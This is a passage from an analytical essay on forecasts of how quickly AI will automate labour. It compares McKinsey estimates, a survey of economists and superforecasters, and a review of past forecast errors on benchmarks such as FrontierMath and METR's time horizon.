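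If AI replaces nearly a tenth of workers by 2030 while total employment hardly falls, most of those workers must find other jobs or other people must fill new ones. Employment can also lag far behind technology. One of the hub's forecasters points out that the number of photographic processing workers took five years to halve after 2010, although their technology was already nearly obsolete. The hub's forecasts therefore don't show how long it will take to get from AI that can automate 10% of labour to AI that can automate 60%.

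The McKinsey Global Institute's estimates for 2035 combine the use of automation with changes in employment. In the base case of *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), automation cuts demand for American labour by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs, while growth elsewhere adds more than 40 million. About 11 million workers may have to change occupation, with a range of 6 million to 16 million depending on how quickly employers adopt the technology and how that affects demand for labour. These modelled figures cover other kinds of automation as well as AI.

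In the Fortune article *McKinsey*, Estrada (2026) reports that automation could take over more than half of US working hours within the decade, including about 80% of hours in office support. If that describes actual use, and use passes 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2035, a logistic curve takes nine and a half years to go from 10% to 60%. This projection is a poor guide to how fast AI's abilities will grow, because McKinsey had already estimated that technology could do 57% of working hours in 2024, which by its estimates puts employers roughly a decade behind what is possible.

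### Why economists' forecasts reveal little about ability

Economists can expect very capable AI and still predict an ordinary economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35046) shows this with separate questions about how capable AI will be and how it will affect the economy. The survey covered economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments.

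Respondents gave probabilities to three levels of AI ability in 2030. An ability counted only if AI would be as cheap and reliable as people are today, whether or not anyone used it:

- In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive.
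- In the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The average economist gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined chance of 61.4%. In the rapid scenario, AI could probably automate more than 60% of labour by 2030, so if it reached 10% in 2025 or later, the interval would be five years at most. The other two scenarios are harder to convert to a share of all work because they give examples of what AI can do.

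Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year. They thought the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and experts attributed only about half of that fall, around 10 million jobs, to AI. If growth were 3.5% instead of 2.5% from 2030 to 2050, output in 2050 would be about 21% higher. In Davidson's simple model, automating 60% of tasks multiplies output by at least 2.5. The economists must therefore expect employers to leave much of AI's ability unused, or expect other limits on growth that the model leaves out.

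The answers also depend on what forecasters have to predict. The median member of the public in this survey expected growth of 2.5% a year. But when Sacher and colleagues put their respondents' beliefs about AI into Anthropic's economic model, the median American's answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030. Either the model's estimate of AI's effect on growth is too high, or people don't take their own expectations about AI into account when they predict growth.

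The two studies also reached different conclusions about why forecasts differ. Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Sacher and colleagues found that Anthropic's staff and other workers link AI doing more of their own work to higher unemployment in almost the same way, and differ mainly over how much AI will be able to do. Both findings can be right, because Sacher and colleagues compared two groups with very different expectations of AI, while most of the disagreement Karger and colleagues found was within groups. But if experts disagree so much about AI's economic effects, a growth forecast reveals little about how quickly the forecaster expects AI to improve.

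### How well recent forecasts have done

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest behind. AI experts did better but were also too slow. The heads of AI companies were slightly too fast, and what they predicted for the next six months typically took six to 18. Todd's own forecasts were faster than most, but two of them still fell far short:

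| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
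| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

A forecaster can get the dates wrong and still get the interval right. Suppose a forecaster said in 2024 that AI would be able to automate 10% of labour in 2030 and 60% in 2036, and it actually reached 10% in 2026. If the forecaster had the pace right but underestimated how good AI already was, 60% would also come four years early, in 2032, and the interval would still be six years. But if AI was improving three times as fast as the forecaster thought, 60% would come in 2028 and the interval would be two years.

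The results in the table look more like the second case. Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which implies about two and a half years to go from 10% to 60%. The score actually rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months, which implies seven months to go from 10% to 60%. If most forecasters of METR's time horizon answered around August 2025, when Todd joined the forecasting panel, they expected it to reach three hours in 16 months, and it took eight. In that case, progress was about twice as fast as they expected, whatever the horizon was when they answered.

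Todd's explanation also involves the pace of progress, which had sped up in 2024. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the older one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who make this mistake expect low scores that are rising slowly to keep rising slowly.

If AI improves twice as fast as American workers expect, the interval implied by their answers falls from ten years to five. A correction of that size may not apply to all work, because the largest forecasting errors were in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and AI has improved especially quickly. Other forecasts have been too fast. Todd estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, so an interval taken from that scenario should be about 10% to 40% longer.

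Forecasts about the economy have needed less correction. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on output or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may even be too high. But these forecasts cover only the earliest part of adoption, when predicting little change is usually safe.
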